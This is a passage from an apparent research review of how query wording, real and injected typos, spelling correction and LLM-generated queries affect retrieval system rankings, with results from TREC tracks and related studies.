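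The absence of significant reversals is also weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. DL21 has 53 seed queries and DL22 has 76, and the team used a strict correction because it compared so many systems. A real reversal with a margin of 0.02 on each side would therefore probably not be significant. The published shares are rounded averages, so a value of 0.00 could include a few reversals. The DL22 figures need particular caution because the rows for user groups and plain text changes are identical in all seven columns, which may be a copying error.

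The study also has no baseline for how much the rankings change by chance. The team could rank the systems on the first of each profile's three variants and again on the second. If tau between those two rankings were also about 0.74, changing the profile would affect the rankings no more than ordinary variation in wording does.

Ma and colleagues report even lower agreement between system rankings on human and generated queries. The average tau was 0.49 for the prompt that restricts concepts and 0.31 for the expert prompt, so roughly a quarter and a third of system pairs, respectively, changed order. But they compared only three lexical systems and ranked them separately for each backstory. With three systems and no ties, tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, and a ranking based on a single backstory is very noisy. Missing judgments may also have caused some of the swaps, since they were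 most common for the expert queries.

### Which systems are in the comparison

A different set of systems might produce real reversals. The four neural re-rankers in Alaofi and colleagues' study presumably all depend on a lexical first step, so a typo would tend to hurt them together. Alaofi and colleagues also point out that their systems were not designed to handle variants, and that the small interaction probably understates what variants could reveal. In Li and colleagues' study, a single typo hurt some dense retrievers far more than others, so a retriever that leads on clean queries could easily fall behind on misspelled ones.

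The choice of which systems to rank can change tau greatly. In Balog and colleagues' experiment on TREC-DL-2020, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the human assessors had a tau of 0.87 when they ranked six artificial rankings of steadily decreasing quality. Including the real systems lowered it to 0.14, with the same judge and queries.

An experimenter comparing systems A and B can test directly whether A's lead over B depends on how queries are worded. For each information need, the experimenter subtracts B's score from A's on the seed query and again on the variants, then tests whether the average difference changes between the two. Suppose A leads by 0.03 on the seeds and trails by 0.02 on the variants, each with a standard error of 0.02. Neither result is significant. But both estimates come from the same needs, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the change of 0.05 also has a standard error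 of 0.02 and is significant. The experimenter could then say that A's advantage depends on the wording, but would need more queries to show that B is better on the variants.

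## Evidence from logged queries and observed searchers

A search log holds queries from people who wanted the results, whereas crowd workers and language models write queries because a researcher asked them to. Alaofi and colleagues noted in 2022 that people who work on an artificial information need are less curious about the results and probably search differently. A log also shows how often each wording and mistake occurs.

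Query logs don't record what people wanted. Someone who typed "jaguar speed" may have meant the animal or the car, so it's hard to find two logged queries that certainly express the same need. For this reason, *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), which tests whether dialect and political leaning affect search results, uses both generated and naturally occurring queries. The generated queries come in matched pairs but may not reflect how people write. In the naturally occurring set, people who write in different dialects may also ask about different topics. The study relies on agreement between the two sets and treats neither as decisive.

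Few logs are public, because searches can reveal who made them. In 2006 AOL released a log in which numbers replaced the users' names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. An overview by Reimer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) shows that many of the large logs researchers have used since are private. The team instead recovered queries from search pages the Internet Archive had saved over 25 years, but those pages are unlikely to be a random sample of searches. Researchers who need misspelled queries still use the AOL log, which predates the iPhone and so contains no typos made on today's phones.

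### How often people misspell, and where

Earlier studies cited in *Embedding-based Query Spelling Correction* (Zelch, Lahmann and Hagen, 2024) found spelling errors in about 10 to 20% of queries. The *Webis Query Spelling Corpus 2017* (2017) falls within that range, with alternative spellings recorded for 9,171 of its 54,772 hand-checked web queries, or 17%. In Penha and colleagues' experiment, injected typos lowered nDCG@10 by 0.25 on TREC-DL-2019. If real typos did as much harm and appeared in 17% of queries, the average loss would be about 0.04 per search.

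Zelch and colleagues also classified the natural errors in ANTIQUE's 200 test queries, which people had posted as questions on Yahoo Answers. They found 63 errors in 53 of the queries.

| Error | Number | Example of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| apostrophe or other special character | 19 | isnt |
| missing letter | 14 | corosion |
| missing or extra space | 13 | abouta |
| wrong letter | 8 | grammer |
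| extra letter | 5 | occurr |
| swapped letters | 4 | rewriet |

Penha and colleagues' three typo edits only replace letters or swap adjacent ones, so they cover 12 of these 63 errors, or 19%. A program that also inserts and deletes letters would cover 31, about half. Many of the missing apostrophes may not be typing errors, because software probably removed them before anyone recorded the questions. The lack of an edit that removes spaces is more serious, because BM25 would treat "fishinglicense" as one unknown word.

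Penha and colleagues added their typos to these same 200 queries, so about a quarter of their seed queries already contained an error. This may be one more reason why added typos did less harm on ANTIQUE than on TREC-DL-2019.

Random edits don't reproduce the cause of an error either. People often misspell a name because they have heard it but never seen it written, which may explain "natalie holloway" for Natalee Holloway and "citriscidal" for the product Citricidal. Such errors could fall on the most important word in a query more often than random edits do, but none of these studies measured how much more often. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) combines random edits with a dictionary of common misspellings, such as "comittee", because its authors knew of no large set of real misspelled questions. Such a dictionary supplies realistic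 errors for common words but can't cover rare names.

Liang and colleagues compared Amazon reviews with automatically corrected versions to learn which mistakes each reviewer tends to make, then made similar mistakes in up to three words of a product query. The share of searches with the right product in the top ten fell by 10 percentage points for BM25 and by 6 for GTE, a dense retriever. The figure for GTE may be too low because the team discarded any misspelled query whose embedding similarity to the original was below 0.9. A typo that greatly shifts one embedding model's vector probably shifts another's too, so the filter probably removed the typos that hurt dense retrievers most.

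### The same retrievers on real and injected typos

Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, tested nine retrievers on injected and real typos. They injected one random error into each query of existing test sets, including TREC-DL-2019, and repeated this ten times. To test real typos, they built DL-Typo, a set of 60 misspelled AOL queries with corrected versions. They ran both versions through seven of the retrievers and judged every passage ranked in the top ten by any of them.

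The table gives nDCG@10 for five of the retrievers. "BERT" is an ordinary dense retriever, and "typo training" means its training queries included injected typos. CharacterBERT builds a vector for each word from its letters, so a typo doesn't break the word into fragments. Self-teaching trains a model to give passages the same scores for a misspelled query as for the correctly spelled one.

| Retriever | Clean | Injected typo | Loss | Corrected | Real typo | Loss |
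|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.497 | 0.256 | 48% | 0.527 | 0.212 | 60% |
| BERT | 0.608 | 0.298 | 51% | 0.722 | 0.283 | 61% |
| CharacterBERT | 0.609 | 0.355 | 42% | 0.716 | 0.297 | 59% |
| BERT, typo training | 0.620 | 0.434 | 30% | 0.737 | 0.408 | 45% |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 0.643 | 0.519 | 19% | 0.706 | 0.473 | 33% |

All nine retrievers lost a larger share of their score on the real typos than on the generated ones. The two sets contain different queries, and the AOL ones may be shorter, so this doesn't prove that real typos are worse. Injecting random typos into the 60 corrected queries would show how much of the difference comes from the typos.

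The retrievers' rankings on injected and real typos agree much better than their losses do. The seven retrievers whose results Zhuang and Zuccon judged come in the same order on both. Adding the other two, ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2, lowers Kendall's tau to 0.72, but 20 to 30% of their top ten passages on DL-Typo have no judgment, which could account for some of the differences in order.

The design of DL-Typo makes agreement more likely. Zhuang and Zuccon chose 15 queries for each of the four types of error that their injection program produces (extra, missing, wrong and swapped letters), and left out other errors, such as missing spaces. The proportions aren't natural either, because swapped letters make up a quarter of DL-Typo but only 4 of the 31 errors of these types in ANTIQUE. Only 3 of the 15 wrong letters in DL-Typo came from a neighboring key. If that is typical, the keyboard edit imitates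 few of the typos people make.

Researchers have continued to use DL-Typo as a check on injected typos. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023), for example, evaluates several training methods on both DL-Typo and misspelled MS MARCO queries.

Error rates from logs help in choosing between these retrievers. CharacterBERT with self-teaching scores slightly lower than ordinary BERT on the corrected queries, but it scores higher overall once about 8% of queries contain a typo. At 17%, the rate in the Webis corpus, it would score about 0.02 points higher, although with only 60 queries the difference isn't statistically significant until the rate reaches about 30%.

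### Spelling correction before the search

Microsoft's Bing spell checker removed nearly all of the loss on DL-Typo. When Zhuang and Zuccon ran the misspelled queries through it first, the ordinary BERT retriever scored 0.716, compared with 0.722 on the queries that people had corrected. With pyspellchecker, a simple open-source program, the retriever scored only 0.475.

The Bing checker recovered 88% of the loss from injected typos, compared with 99% for real ones. Zhuang and Zuccon tested the injected typos on MS MARCO and measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, averaged over the queries. The typos lowered it from 0.325 to 0.136, and the checker brought it back to 0.303. The queries and measures differ between the two results, but a checker that learned from search data would plausibly handle people's mistakes better than random ones.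 If so, a test with injected typos overstates the loss that remains after a good checker has corrected the queries. However, the real typos in DL-Typo are only those that annotators recognized and could correct, which also favors the checker.

A weak spell checker can make search worse overall because it also changes correct queries. On MS MARCO, pyspellchecker raised BERT's score by 0.095 on misspelled queries but lowered it by 0.049 on correct ones. It helps overall only if more than about a third of queries contain a typo, which is twice the rate in the Webis corpus.

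Zelch and colleagues got similar results with BM25 on ANTIQUE, where they compared four correctors, including an experimental one that searches word vectors for corrections.

| Corrector | Errors fixed, of 63 | Incorrect changes | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| word vectors | 9 | 0 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48 | 42 | 0.49 |
| Hunspell | 14 | 52 | 0.48 |
| pyspellchecker | 17 | 75 | 0.43 |

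Hunspell, which many office programs and browsers use, and pyspellchecker made changes such as "wifi" to "wife" and "rabit" to "habit". Only GPT-3.5 corrected the names. Some of its changes counted as incorrect only added a harmless question mark, but it also added phrases like "corrected search query" to a few queries. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

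Even picking the highest-scoring of the five versions of each query raised BM25's average only from 0.51 to 0.52. If the whole gain came from the 53 misspelled queries, they would have gained about 0.04 each, though this figure is rough because the averages are rounded. Many of the natural errors in ANTIQUE therefore seem to do BM25 little harm, whereas the errors in DL-Typo lowered its score by 0.32. How harmful real errors appear depends greatly on whether missing apostrophes are counted as errors.

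Misspelled specialist terms are harder to correct. *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* (2023) describes a spell checker for AppSource, Microsoft's marketplace for business software. The developers trained the checker entirely on generated typos and left phonetic errors and typos involving several letters for later work.

### Real and generated queries in TREC 2023

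TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track offered an early comparison of real queries with ones that language models wrote from scratch. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024) describes how the track's team drew 1,000 passages at random and used GPT-4 to discard those that made little sense out of context. GPT-4 and T5 then wrote queries that the remaining passages would answer. Professional assessors kept 31 of the 97 candidates, dropping those that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant documents.

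When people judged the results for both sets, the rankings of 31 systems on real and generated queries had a tau of 0.82, so 43 of the 465 pairs of systems changed order. The *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) also describes the two sets as giving similar scores and rankings. This tau is below the usual threshold of 0.9, but both sets are small. Splitting the 51 real queries in half at random and comparing the two rankings would show how much disagreement to expect from chance.

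The wording differed more than the rankings did. GPT-4's queries averaged 10.7 words, compared with 5.8 for the real ones. Those from T5, which had been trained on MS MARCO, averaged 5.7. In their 2025 follow-up, Rahmani and colleagues found that "how" made up 4.4% of the words in the real queries but only 1.1% in the generated ones.

The result applies only partly to query variants, because each generated query expresses a new information need and has no seed query to compare it with. The generated queries may have scored higher because their topics were easier, because their wording was clearer, or because the model had just been given a passage containing the answer. In the 2023 track, however, most systems kept their order when both the information needs and the style of the queries changed.

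### Watching 64 people search

In a laboratory, the researcher sets the task, so they know the searcher's intent, and they can ask people why they chose their words. The 2026 study by Abu Onq and colleagues had eight participants for each combination of age (18 to 42, or 50 and over), gender, and language (English only, or several languages). Each person typed a first query for each of six tasks, such as finding a chicken soup recipe or learning how to recycle a car battery. They then searched Google and explained their choices in an interview.

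Older participants wrote longer queries, with more punctuation and more words that weren't in the backstory. In the interviews, they described working out their criteria in advance, while younger participants more often relied on the search engine to infer what they meant. Men wrote longer queries than women, and multilingual participants phrased their queries as questions more often. The task also had a strong effect, and more demanding tasks led to longer queries.

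Search logs show the opposite pattern for age and gender. *Demographic differences in search engine use with implications for cohort selection* (2018) found that queries averaged about three words, and that younger people and women wrote longer ones, although the effect of age was small. Both results could be right, because everyone in the laboratory had the same six tasks, whereas younger people in a log may simply search for different things. But the laboratory sample is small, with 32 people in each group compared, and the study made so many comparisons that some would be significant by chance. Abu Onq and colleagues themselves suggest a statistical model that accounts for the number of comparisons and for each person having written several queries.

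The team also tested whether a language model could imitate individual participants. The model inferred a profile of a person's search habits, such as how much they plan or explore, and then wrote queries to match. The table shows the average embedding similarity between its queries and the person's own.

| Information about the person | Similarity |
|---|---|
| none | 0.11 |
| age, gender and language | 0.37 |
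| interview | 0.63 |
| age, gender, language and interview | 0.68 |

Demographic details alone helped much less than the interview, which is a reason for caution about prompts that describe only a type of person. But the interview scores may be inflated. The team built each profile from some of the tasks and tested it on others, yet they interviewed participants after all six and asked about the words they had used. The transcript could therefore contain words from the queries that the model had to predict. Abu Onq and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest masking those passages.

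The score of 0.11 is also surprisingly low. Two queries about chicken soup should be fairly similar whoever wrote them, so the condition without a profile may have had some other problem. The similarity between two participants' queries for the same task would be a better baseline. The simulation test didn't compare the search results.

### Longer requests to AI assistants

A test set that matches today's searches may soon be out of date. Alaofi and colleagues observed in 2022 that queries were getting longer, and people now often give AI assistants requests of several sentences. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues give this shift as their reason for generating narratives for TREC's 2025 RAG Track (*Automating Generation of Long-Form Queries*, 2026).

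Short queries from earlier benchmarks were first grouped by topic. For each group, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a first-person request of two or three sentences, then reworded the other's request. A person picked the best of the four versions.

One group included "what does a grassroots organization mean" and "meaning of community in science". The narrative made from it is a request for a thorough understanding of communities, including their definition in science, the role of grassroots organizations, and nation-building. Different people probably typed the original queries for unrelated reasons, so perhaps nobody had the combined need. The prompt also suggested adding a topic from outside the original queries. The narratives are therefore based on real searches but don't represent real people's requests.

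Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether people could recognize the generated narratives by mixing 25 of them with 25 that people had written for a TREC task in 2006. Three annotators labeled each narrative, and the researchers used the majority label.

| Narrative | Labeled human | Labeled generated | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| human-written | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| generated | 11 | 12 | 2 |

The paper emphasizes that annotators judged 44% of the generated narratives to be human-written. But they judged 76% of the human-written ones that way, so they probably had some ability to tell the two kinds apart. Although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), a test with only 50 narratives can't establish that the two kinds are indistinguishable.

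The annotators also didn't see the narratives in the form that the track used. GPT-5 had first rewritten them in the style of the 2006 task, where a typical narrative begins "The analyst is interested in". In their original form, the generated narratives had about the same number of words per sentence as the human examples but more than twice as many connectors, such as "and" (4.7 per sentence compared with 2.2). The human examples weren't requests to an AI assistant, so a comparison with logged requests to assistants would be more informative.

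Longer requests may affect which system scores best, and by how much. The dense retriever Arctic-Embed led BM25 by 0.27 points of nDCG@10 on the short queries of the 2024 track and by 0.17 on the 2025 narratives. The topics also changed, so length may not be the cause. Comparing results for each narrative with results for a short query about the same need would isolate the effect of length. A single typo probably also matters less in a long request, since it affects only about 2% of the words in a typical narrative.
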